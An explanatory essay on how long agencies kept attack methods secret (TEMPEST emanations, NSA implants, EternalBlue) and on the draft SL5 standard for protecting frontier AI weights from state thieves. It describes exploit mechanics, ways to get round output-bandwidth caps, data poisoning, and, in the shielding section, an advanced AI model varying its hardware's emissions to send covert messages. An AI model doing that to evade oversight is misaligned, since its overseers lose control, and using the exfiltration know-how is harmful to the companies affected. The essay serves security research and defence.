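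NIST chose the successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, through an open competition, which Lipner considers the best practice. Cryptographers anywhere could attack the candidates on their own computers, and any flaw they found in one copy would be in every copy. Similar scrutiny eventually vindicated the S-boxes and exposed the danger in *Q*. Such scrutiny could work for the parts of an AI company's defences that many companies share, such as encryption software or the devices that hold keys, but it can't work for a whole data centre. No company will let strangers attack its data centre for sixteen years, and a flaw in one company's network may not exist in another's.

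## Attack methods that agencies kept secret for years

Secret knowledge can improve a security requirement only if agencies know attacks that outside experts don't. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years before the public did, but one example isn't enough to tell how common such leads are. Declassified papers, leaks and thefts have since exposed several other secret methods. These cases give a rough idea of how long such secrets last, and of whether an agency could have published the defence while keeping the attack secret.

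### Reading messages from stray signals

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer. It combined each message with a tape of random characters used only once, a method that nobody can break mathematically. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Laboratories noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the mixer advanced a step. He found that he could read the message by studying the spikes. This account comes from *TEMPEST*, an article that NSA printed in a secret in-house journal in 1972 and declassified in 2007.

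Bell reported the effect to the Army's Signal Corps, whose officers doubted that anyone could exploit something so faint in the field. So Bell's engineers moved into a building in New York about 80 feet across the street from an Army cipher office and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text the office was handling.

Bell then built a shielded mixer, but it trapped heat and was hard to maintain, and the Army would have had to recall every machine from the field. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across around their cipher offices. The government had kept the problem so secret that it forgot about it after the war, when the people involved went home and the files were lost or destroyed. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem in the same model of mixer and read messages a quarter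 of a mile down the line.

The NSA's predecessor responded by ordering cipher offices to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once to confuse a listener, or get a waiver. The NSA calls the distance "quite arbitrary" and explains that it was the largest area most stations could control. It was not based on any secret knowledge of what an enemy could do.

The agency gave the whole problem the cover name TEMPEST. Outsiders knew little of its history. According to *secret history of tempest* (2008), Joel McNamara, who for years kept the best public collection of material on the subject, would have dated the discovery about ten years later than it happened.

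### How a signal escapes

A changing electric current produces radio waves, so every wire in a computer acts as a small transmitting antenna. If the current changes with the data, so do the waves. The waves can travel half a mile or more through the air. They can also pass into a nearby telephone line, power cable or water pipe, which may carry them for more than a mile. Leaks from a cipher machine are the most damaging, because they may reveal the key as well as the message.

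Engineers call circuits that carry unencrypted secrets "red" and all others, including those that carry encrypted text, "black". They keep the two apart, ground them separately and put filters on any line that leaves the building. If a red cable runs beside an ordinary telephone line, the telephone line can pick up the message and carry it out of the building, even when the encryption works perfectly.

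In 1956 the US Navy's research laboratory found a way to run cipher equipment at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. Signals from some parts, which a listener could in theory have used from half a mile away, became undetectable beyond 20 feet. But operators worried that the equipment would be unreliable at the lower voltage, so the NSA built a switch into its new machines that restored the old one. Almost all installations went ahead without the full protection.

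### Van Eck's television set

In 1985, van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* showed the public how easy this eavesdropping could be. A few people had mentioned the risk in print since 1967, but most experts believed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could exploit it. Much of today's advice on emanations draws on van Eck's demonstration.

Screens then drew their picture line by line, as televisions did, and amplified the picture signal to several hundred volts. The stray signal was therefore much like a television broadcast, except that it lacked the pulses that a set uses to time the start of each line. Van Eck supplied those pulses with an add-on that cost about $15. With an ordinary television he could read a screen 50 metres away, and he estimated that a better antenna would extend this to a kilometre for a screen in a plastic case. In February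 1985 he and the BBC parked a van with a ten-metre mast in London and read screens inside buildings. None of the many onlookers asked what they were doing. The Dutch radio authority had already had complaints from people whose televisions were showing a nearby travel agency's data.

Every screen he measured met the limits then proposed for radio interference. Shielding could double or triple a screen's price, so he suggested drawing the screen's lines in a secret, changing order instead, which would cost about $20 a terminal. He thought that would be enough for most homes and offices. Armies that could afford shielding had little reason to develop a cheap, partial defence, and civilian engineers could not work on one until they knew about the problem.

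### From an emission limit to a guarded zone

Engineers compare signal strengths in decibels (dB). A difference of 10 dB means ten times the power, and 20 dB means a hundred times. As a signal spreads out from its source, its power covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. In free space, moving from a distance *d*₀ to a distance *d* therefore weakens it by

loss in dB = 20 × log₁₀(*d* ÷ *d*₀)

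Ten times the distance costs the listener 20 dB.

The official emission limits are secret, but Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, worked out what a public one might look like. He wanted to protect a computer screen against an eavesdropper 30 metres away, using a test at one metre. These factors help the defender:

- The extra distance weakens the signal by about 30 dB.
- Walls take away at least another 5 dB in most buildings.
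- Natural radio noise at a quiet site amounts to 27 dB, measured against a field of one microvolt per metre.
- The eavesdropper's receiver adds 10 dB of noise of its own.

The eavesdropper gains 16 dB from a group of antennas small enough to hide in a vehicle. A screen also redraws the same picture many times a second, and averaging 32 copies gains another 15 dB. The limit is therefore

30 + 5 + 27 + 10 − 16 − 15 = 41 dB

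If a screen's emissions stay within 41 dB at one metre, the signal an eavesdropper receives is no stronger than the noise. It would have to be about 10 dB stronger for the text to be readable.

The same calculation gives the distance a screen's owner has to guard, which is 30 metres if emissions are at Kuhn's limit, 300 metres if they are 20 dB above it, and 3 metres if they are 20 dB below. Ordinary rules on radio interference allow about 61 dB more than Kuhn's limit, so under ideal conditions somebody could pick up a legal device's emissions from kilometres away.

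In 1958 the US military first decided, again somewhat arbitrarily, that a typical installation could guard a 50-foot zone, and then set emission limits to match. NATO now has three levels of equipment, for eavesdroppers who can get within about one metre, 20 metres or 100 metres. NIST's *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* describes the three corresponding American levels only as the highest, moderate and least containment of signals. An outsider can estimate from NATO's distances that the strictest limit is about 26 dB below the middle one, and the middle one about 14 dB below the loosest, but can't work out the limits themselves from the distances alone.

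The NSA has a good reason to keep the limits secret. Anyone who knows a limit and the distance it protects can reverse Kuhn's calculation to work out how good a receiver the NSA expects an enemy to have. That could also reveal how well the NSA's own receivers work.

### A public duty to meet a secret limit

A standard clause for US defence contracts, *Protection Against Compromising Emanations* (2019), requires the contractor to supply or use only equipment accredited under the NSA's TEMPEST standard or another standard named in the contract. Under a companion rule, *Compromising emanations*, the office requesting the equipment must specify which standard applies and how compliance will be checked. Both rules are public, but the government has blacked out the emission limits and much of the test procedure in the released copy of the NSA's standard.

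A contractor can comply with TEMPEST rules without knowing the secret limits, by buying from a list of certified products. NSA certifies a product after the manufacturer shows that it meets the standard. Only manufacturers and test laboratories need to see the secret part, so this system works better than a confidential annex, which an AI company would have to show to its own engineers. It suits requirements that a customer can meet by buying equipment, but it would not work for a rule on how administrators should behave. The draft Security Level 5 standard extends TEMPEST rules to AI data centres.

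The buyer has little means of checking the equipment. The Council of the EU's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2019) acknowledges that a customer often "simply has to rely on the information provided by the company itself". The customer can ask a national authority for a certificate. But new products appeared faster than the authorities could update their lists, so the authorities have been moving from approving products to accrediting companies. An authority may retest a company's equipment at first but later read only the company's paperwork, which leaves the customer relying on the manufacturer's information again.

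Kuhn objected that the secrecy let only a few cleared contractors compete. Designers of ordinary products never learned about the problem, so they missed precautions that would have cost little at an early stage. Users could not tell what level of protection they were paying for, and researchers avoided a field in which they would have to reinvent secret work. He also wanted independent scientists to check the reasoning behind any limits, in case signals intelligence agencies had influenced the limits to keep eavesdropping possible.

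Lawmakers were still making this complaint in March 2026, when Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked Congress's audit office to investigate. The letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) criticizes the government for not warning the public or requiring phone and computer manufacturers to build in protection. TechSpot's *Lawmakers launch probe into hidden "eavesdropping" risks in modern computers* also reports Wyden's warning that states' techniques tend to "trickle down" to criminals.

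A memorandum by Congress's research service, attached to the letter, gives two reasons to think the danger is smaller. Ordinary cyberattacks succeed so often that attackers rarely need stray signals, and large data centres already have some protection because they are physically separate and run many machines at once. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* also notes that there are few published cases of an attacker gaining anything practical this way, but this is weak evidence because someone listening from across the street leaves no trace on the victim's computer.

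### The NSA's equipment catalogue

In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published about fifty pages, most dated 2008 or 2009, from an NSA catalogue of spying equipment. The agency's hackers could order from the catalogue, and many entries listed a price.

One item, RAGEMASTER, cost $30 and fitted inside the cable between a computer and its monitor. It contained no transmitter. An operator pointed a radar beam at it from a distance, and the reflection varied with the picture signal in the cable, so the operator could reconstruct the screen. The Soviets had used the same principle in 1945, when they gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a microphone that needed no battery and worked only when somebody beamed radio waves at it. The United States displayed the seal at the United Nations in 1960, but outside experts did not learn until 2013 that the NSA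 had a small, cheap version for computer screens. Within a year Michael Ossmann, an American radio designer, had built similar reflectors from little more than a transistor and a short wire.

In 2026 Chinese researchers showed that an attacker can eavesdrop on a device by beaming signals at it, even when nobody has tampered with it. *Active electromagnetic data exfiltration from various home/office devices* (Laskov, 2026) reports that they recovered sound from headphones up to 30 metres away and from landline telephones up to three metres away. *Even Concrete Walls Can't Stop This Headphone Eavesdropping Attack* (Leong, 2026) reports that the method works through solid walls. A section headed "Flooding" in the NSA's 1972 article may concern the same idea, but the agency still withholds almost all of that section.

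Another catalogue item, IRATEMONK, altered the built-in software of hard drives from four manufacturers so that the NSA's program could return after the owner had erased the disk and reinstalled their software. Specialists knew that a drive's built-in software could be replaced, but not that an agency had made this work on several brands by 2008. The hobbyist Jeroen Domburg demonstrated the technique at a public event in the summer of 2013, months before the catalogue leaked.

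A third item, GODSURGE, relied on a chip attached to the debugging connector of a Dell server's processor. Engineers use such connectors to test processors, and had long known that the connectors give nearly complete control of the processor. GODSURGE resembles the invented maintenance chip described at the start, and it shows that at least one agency considered such an attack practical by 2008.

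### The Shadow Brokers

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016. Nobody has publicly established who they were. The first batch dated from 2013 or earlier and attacked firewalls. Cisco confirmed that one tool, EXTRABACON, used a flaw the company had not known about. An attacker who could send management queries to the firewall could overfill a part of its memory and then log in without a valid password. Programmers had understood this type of mistake for decades, so only the location of this one was secret. Another tool in the batch used a flaw that Cisco had corrected in 2011.

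In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which attacked Windows through an old file-sharing protocol called SMB version 1. The flaw was a small error in arithmetic:

1. A computer sends Windows a list of file attributes and states the list's length.
2. Windows works out how much of the list is valid and reserves enough memory for that part.
3. It then corrects the stated length. The length occupies four bytes, but Windows overwrites only the lower two.
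4. Suppose the stated length is 65,536 bytes and only 65,000 are valid. The upper two bytes still stand for 65,536, so the "corrected" length is 65,536 + 65,000 = 130,536.
5. Windows uses this length when it copies the list, and runs far past the end of the reserved memory. The attacker arranges for the excess to contain instructions that the computer will carry out.

The victim did not have to click on anything, and the attacker did not need a password.

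The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Some officials had thought the tool so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. The agency told Microsoft only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

On 12 May a ransomware program called WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded payment, began spreading by itself using EternalBlue. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped it by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The patch had been available for two months, so early disclosure would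 not have protected everyone, but disclosing the flaw five years earlier would have given hospitals more time to install it.

An agency can also reveal a tool by using it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of some of the same NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed. Theft remains a problem too. SC Media's *Senator Wyden seeks review of federal law enforcement hacking tools* (2026) mentions tools that a former defence contractor stole and foreign adversaries reportedly used against Ukraine and cryptocurrency owners.

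### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. The process began around 2010, and the White House published its current charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board votes. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for spying. Every year, the board must reconsider any flaw it has kept secret.

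The NSA provides the secretariat. The charter exempts flaws that the government has promised a foreign partner or a private supplier to keep secret, and it excludes some kinds of weakness altogether, such as the misuse of a feature that works as designed. A method like reading stray signals would therefore probably never reach the board.

Outsiders can't judge whether the board strikes the right balance. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had considered in earlier years, but did not say how many it kept secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it reviewed, but it did not say how long it had used them first.

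### How long the secrets lasted

The table counts from the earliest year in which somebody is known to have had the secret.

| Method or flaw | Known in secret by | Public in | Years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text from stray signals | 1943 | 1985 | 42 | Van Eck's research, after brief warnings in print from 1967 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 | Academic research |
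| Weakness in the first Secure Hash Algorithm | 1995 | 1998 | 3 | Academic research |
| Altered hard-drive software | 2008 | 2013 | 5 | Public demonstration, then the leaked catalogue |
| Radar reflector in a video cable | 2008 | 2013 | 5 | Leaked catalogue |
| Implant on a server's debugging connector | 2008 | 2013 | 5 | Leaked catalogue |
| Cisco firewall flaw | 2013 | 2016 | 3 | Shadow Brokers |
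| Windows flaw behind EternalBlue | 2012 | 2017 | 5 | Theft, then Microsoft's patch |

The typical gap is five years. Gaps seem to have shrunk since the 1940s, but the table can include only secrets that somebody exposed, which makes recent gaps look short. If an agency discovered a method in 2010 and keeps it secret for 42 years, it won't appear here until 2052. Leaks also end some secrets early, and without the Shadow Brokers, the Windows flaw might have stayed secret much longer. Most of the starting dates are the latest possible, because an agency may have known a method for years before it printed a catalogue.

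One dataset partly avoids this bias. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 software flaws from a private group that had found and kept them, including many that were still secret. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, and outsiders found about 6% of them in any given year. All the flaws came from one group, but the result suggests that five years is not an exaggeration.

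The agencies' lead matters less if they and their adversaries seldom need secret methods. In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking group, said publicly that unknown flaws were not the usual way into a large network, because other ways were easier, less risky and often more productive. When agencies from thirteen countries described a Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies in August 2025, they said the hackers had succeeded with publicly known flaws, and that nobody had seen them use an unknown one. Even the Russian program NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion of damage in June 2017, combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords, which let it into computers that already had the patch.

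Unknown flaws still matter. The Five Eyes agencies found that attackers began using most of the top exploited flaws of 2023 before a patch existed. States may also save their best methods for organisations they cannot break into more easily, and those intrusions are the least likely to appear in statistics.

### Which defences give the attack away

For seven of the eight entries in the table, an agency could have recommended a useful defence without revealing the attack. The NSA did so with DES's tables and the corrected hash algorithm, although the hash correction showed researchers where to look. Requiring drives to accept only software signed by their manufacturer would have blocked many attempts to alter them, and it is ordinary good practice. Closing a server's debugging connector before delivery and buying cables at random from a shop's stock are also ordinary good practice.

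Patching the firewall and Windows flaws reveals them, because anyone can compare the software before and after a patch. Owners could have taken broader measures that didn't reveal the flaws, such as restricting who could send management queries to a firewall and switching off SMB version 1. In September 2016, Microsoft publicly urged customers to stop using that protocol, apparently without knowing about EternalBlue.

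Stray signals are the exception, because any rule on shielding reveals that there is something to shield. In 1954 the Soviet Union published standards for suppressing radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, even though teleprinters caused less interference. According to NSA, American analysts later took this as a sign that the Soviets knew stray signals could leak information. The United States could keep its emission limits secret, but it could not require certified equipment in public contracts without admitting that the danger existed.

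Seven out of eight is probably too favourable, because it is easy to choose the right general precaution once the attack is known. Organisations also have to decide which general precautions to take first. In January 2017, after the Shadow Brokers had listed some of the Windows tools by name, the US government's computer emergency team advised organisations, as known best practice, to switch off SMB version 1 and block the protocol at the edge of their networks. A hospital that followed the advice would have been much safer four months later, but the advice gave no reason to put that precaution before the others.

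## A draft standard for protecting AI models from the strongest states

Governments publish many of the rules they use to protect their own secrets, such as how to build a room for top secret documents, so people who have never seen a secret report on espionage can still copy these precautions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to companies that build frontier models. The draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, is voluntary and comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier.

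The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security, a deputy head from Anthropic and Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking group and later its cybersecurity work. They do not necessarily endorse all of it. Data centre operators and chip suppliers also take part, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

This draft is mainly about attacks by the strongest states, whereas the European standard EN 304 223 never mentions state attackers. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

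### RAND's five attackers and five levels

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the size of a single operation. Each security level should stop the class with the same number.

| Class and level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
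| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100, with a state's resources | A year | $10 million | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies |
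| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

The leading states can each run more than a hundred class 4 operations a year, but only a handful in class 5. The same report, RAND (2024), cautiously defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" class 5 operations. The task force's definition omits "be claimed to" and "most", which makes it sound more like a promise. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

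RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security. With their help, it listed 38 ways of stealing weights and scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (least feasible) to 5. For example, using a large stock of unknown software flaws scored 1 for the two weakest classes and 2, 4 and 5 for the three stronger ones. Tricking employees scored 3 even for amateurs.

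Some of this probably rests on secret knowledge. RAND usually wanted public evidence that somebody had used a method, but for a few advanced state methods it accepted the word of several experts that real cases existed. This let the experts share a conclusion without describing a case. Readers can't check such conclusions, and averaging the experts' scores may have weakened them. Opinions differed most about the strongest attackers. Some experts thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a class 5 attacker. A published score doesn't show whether guesses outweighed the views of people who knew of real operations.

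The task force has begun turning the highest level into a standard, although Nevo and colleagues had written that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard".

### The isolated network and its enclaves

The draft builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, where NIST asks for interlocking double doors at "organization-defined locations", the draft specifies every entrance and exit of the protected rooms, which an auditor can check without a security clearance.

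The weights stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that do everything requiring direct access to the weights, including training and running the model. Each enclave must fit in one building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. A larger network surrounds the enclaves, and AI models can run research experiments in confined parts of it with code that people have not fully reviewed. Neither the enclaves nor the larger network may connect to any outside network.

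The larger network can link a company's sites, but every link needs two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of knowing a way through each device, and the two chances are independent, the chance of getting through both is one in a hundred. The chances aren't independent if both devices share a flawed algorithm. Two products from different suppliers would have had the same weakness if both used Dual_EC_DRBG with the NSA's points.

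### The administrator and the server again

Under the agencies' 2024 guidance, a bribed administrator might still be able to copy the weights from a server's memory during a repair. The SL5 draft requires data to stay encrypted until it is inside the AI accelerator, the chip that does the model's calculations. The accelerator must block the server from accessing its memory, even if the server's administrator orders otherwise. This should also stop the hypothetical maintenance chip, as long as that chip can read only the server's memory.

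No company can buy all of this yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor for some of the protection, and that commercial suppliers don't design against physical attacks. An attacker who controls the server might also extract data by combining individually harmless operations. They suggest that the accelerator could enforce an approved order of operations, but they don't know whether this is practical for normal training and research. Chip designers need to know about such requirements years in advance.

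For other hardware, the draft mostly refers readers to NIST's supply-chain guidance. Companies should keep lists of approved manufacturers, pass their requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. They should also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Testing a sample can reveal a faulty design, but it could easily miss a single server that an intelligence service altered during shipping.

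The draft also covers people who could give an attacker access. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from someone at the highest level. Every employee fills in a private version of the form that Americans complete for a government clearance, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest.

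### Shielded rooms and racks

The rooms need radio shielding and continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and they normally have no windows. Wireless devices are forbidden. The racks inside that hold the enclave's machines need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz.

Kuhn's emission limit for a screen gives a rough idea of how demanding this is. Ordinary equipment may legally exceed that limit by about 61 dB, so a rack with 100 dB of shielding would bring it 39 dB below the limit. Unlike a screen, a server also doesn't usually repeat the same signal many times a second, so an eavesdropper would find it harder to average out the noise. The authors ask whether a weaker specification would be enough, but they also want shielding because an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions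 to send messages.

### How long a model takes to leave

The draft's most distinctive control is a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Weights are very large and a model's useful answers are usually small, so a slow connection can carry the answers and still make it impractical to steal the weights. The time needed is

seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A one-terabyte model has 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits:

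- At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.
- At 100 megabits per second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

A model ten times as large takes ten times as long to steal. A thief who had to hide in ordinary traffic, and so used only 1% of the slower connection, would need about 25 years.

Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the cap and list it among their open questions, but they want it to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. By that test, 1 megabit per second is too fast for a one-terabyte model, because a class 5 attacker has years. To make an undetected theft last five years, the company would have to limit the connection to about 51 kilobits per second. That is enough for about 1,000 words of plain text a second, or roughly the output of twenty copies of the model each writing 50 words a second. A company with thousands of AI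 researchers at work would need a faster connection or would have to keep most of their output inside. The draft recommends keeping the output inside, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only results.

The simple calculation also leaves out several things that help a thief:

- Compression can shrink the model. If each weight takes up 16 bits and the thief rounds it to 4, the 93 days become 23, at some cost in quality.
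- Two enclaves may hold the same model. If each leaks a different half, the theft takes half as long.
- Part of the model may be enough. Someone who already has an earlier version might need only the changes.
- A thief can train another model on the answers, which are supposed to leave the enclave. This is distillation, and it may not require the weights at all.
- Transfers too large for the connection must travel on encrypted drives. The cap therefore leads staff to make portable copies of the weights, which only the other controls protect.

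The cap does even less to protect research methods. A twenty-page description of a new training technique is about 60,000 bytes, which takes half a second to send at 1 megabit per second. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Such ideas matter because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a thief needs computers and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, while someone with stolen weights can run the model straight away.

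RAND's experts argued heatedly about capping output. Some thought it extremely useful and barely disruptive, and others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different companies, because the effect of a cap depends on how much larger the model is than the output. The draft says a company needs other controls if the model is only slightly larger.

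### Borrowing rules from people who knew the threats

The draft standard relies heavily on rules that the US government had already made public, because a public document could not cite classified reports.

| Government document | Date | What the draft takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical standards | 2010, with detailed specifications from 2020 | The construction, alarms and soundproofing of secure rooms |
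| TEMPEST/1-92 | 1992 | Protection against stray signals |
| NSA 94-106 | Apparently 1994, from its number | The shielding of racks |
| Instruction 7003 of the Committee on National Security Systems | 2015 | Hardened, alarmed conduits for cables |
| Instruction 1253 of the same committee | 2014 | Controls for classified networks, which later versions will add in full |
| The NSA's handbook on using commercial products for classified work | 2021 | Two encryption devices from different suppliers |

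This is a sensible way to benefit from secrets without learning them. A company can shield a room without knowing which foreign service has tried to eavesdrop on similar rooms, or how. The rules are also far more precise than the European standard's "proportionate protections".

Some of them are old, though. Receivers and computers for analysing signals have improved enormously since 1992, although the physics of stray signals hasn't changed. TEMPEST/1-92 has a worse problem, because the government blacked out its emission limits in the released copy. These are its most important numbers, and a company told to follow the document can't read them unless the government provides them. The draft's list of references links to a copy on a private archive site. The draft also cites the document for the construction of rooms, although its title describes a set of laboratory tests.

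The rules for secure rooms may not suit a data centre, because they were written largely for people who read and discuss secret papers. Soundproofing helps if researchers talk about methods in the room, but it does little to protect weights stored on servers. Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if staff have locked the papers in approved containers and five if they haven't, but staff can't lock a running server in a safe. A data centre also needs a great deal of power and cooling, and every pipe and cable has to pass through the shielded wall. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the rules may need to be updated and expanded for AI data centres.

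The rules also don't show which parts matter most. An outsider who copied the 200-foot zone around American cipher offices in the 1950s would have wrongly thought it reflected secret knowledge of enemy receivers. Today's five-minute alarm response might be based on a study of real burglaries or on how fast guards can usually get there. This matters because the draft lets companies apply only some of the rules for secure rooms, depending on whether they fear just the theft of weights or also sabotage and the theft of methods. Secret knowledge would be most useful for deciding which rules to leave out.

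Copying the text also does not give a company access to the officials who apply it. Before a government agency uses a secure room, an official has to accredit it, and that official may have heard of a new threat and ask for more than the text requires. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the room. The authors ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. An outside auditor could measure the shielding and count the encryption devices, but would know no more about current threats than the company does.

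The draft is stricter in one place than the government rules it is modeled on. Those rules require hardened conduits only for unencrypted traffic from secure rooms, while the draft requires them for all traffic that leaves an enclave's protected area, including encrypted traffic. People who can't find out which attacks are realistic may reasonably add another layer of protection, but they can't tell whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

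### What the authors can't solve alone

The draft gives most prominence to three open questions. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A company can interview an applicant's friends and search the records open to it, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files. If a foreign service has prepared the applicant well, the open records will probably look clean. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff, and the draft leaves open how to screen foreigners to an equivalent standard. It suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law.

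Poisoned data is a harder problem, because even the government may not have a solution. AI companies need text, images and code from outside, and an attacker can plant material in them that corrupts a model during training or misleads it later. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review suspicious items. But according to the draft, even the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so poisoned data could still get into the isolated network.

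The third question is whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices. If not, large transfers between sites will have to go by courier. Companies that train one model across several sites constantly exchange updates between those sites, and the authors think such training might become impossible. They speculate that some forms of it could work with one exchange a day, carried on encrypted drives.

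The government could also help with equipment. The NSA certifies stronger encryption devices than the draft requires, and another programme supplies chips from trusted factories, but only the government and its contractors can get either. RAND had already concluded that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

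For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. The priorities include sharing classified threat intelligence with AI companies, adapting staff vetting to sensitive AI work, and spending public money on protections that a company can't justify commercially. These priorities agree closely with the draft and with RAND's report, but the three sources are not independent. Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's report and *AI Security Priorities*. He also co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and two of his colleagues there advised the task force. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations.

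### What AI companies say about their own security

AI companies have mostly aimed lower than SL5. When Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it said they were chiefly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is close to RAND's third level. The measures included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic expected to lower those limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed. The draft standard is more ambitious, since it is meant to prevent the theft even if nobody notices.

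Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels, recommending roughly SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can automate it. The SL5 draft's main example is a company approaching fully automated AI research, so the two documents recommend different levels for much the same situation. Google's recommendations were for future models and did not show how well the company protected its existing ones.

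Such documents are poor evidence of actual security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover all of risk management, not just the protection of weights. But the paper's main criticism also applies to security. Phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. The paper also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

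Developers may sometimes fall short of the lower levels too. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. RAND expects companies at SL2 and above to keep weights only on servers.

### The cost to research

The obvious objection to SL5 is that it would slow a company down while its competitors carried on. It would slow some safety research too. Researchers who study a model's internal workings to find out whether it is safe need direct access to the weights, so they would have to work in an enclave, where every program would need to be tested and signed before they could run it. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to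 a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Protecting methods could be even more disruptive, because they are in the heads of a company's staff and can't be locked up in one place like weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels to change how a whole organisation works, including where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to.

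Thiergart and colleagues reply that the strictest rules apply only inside the enclaves, and that most experiments, including those AI models design and run, can take place in the larger network with much less review. They also invite evidence that a requirement is unnecessary or that something cheaper would work, and say they may change the draft in response.

Isolation also costs a company sales, because a model on the isolated network can't answer questions from the internet. The company could sell access to a weaker model and keep the best one for itself, but it would earn less. Or it could run a second copy of the best model outside that network, but a thief would then target that copy instead. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered it infeasible to protect a model from the strongest attackers if it interacts with the internet.

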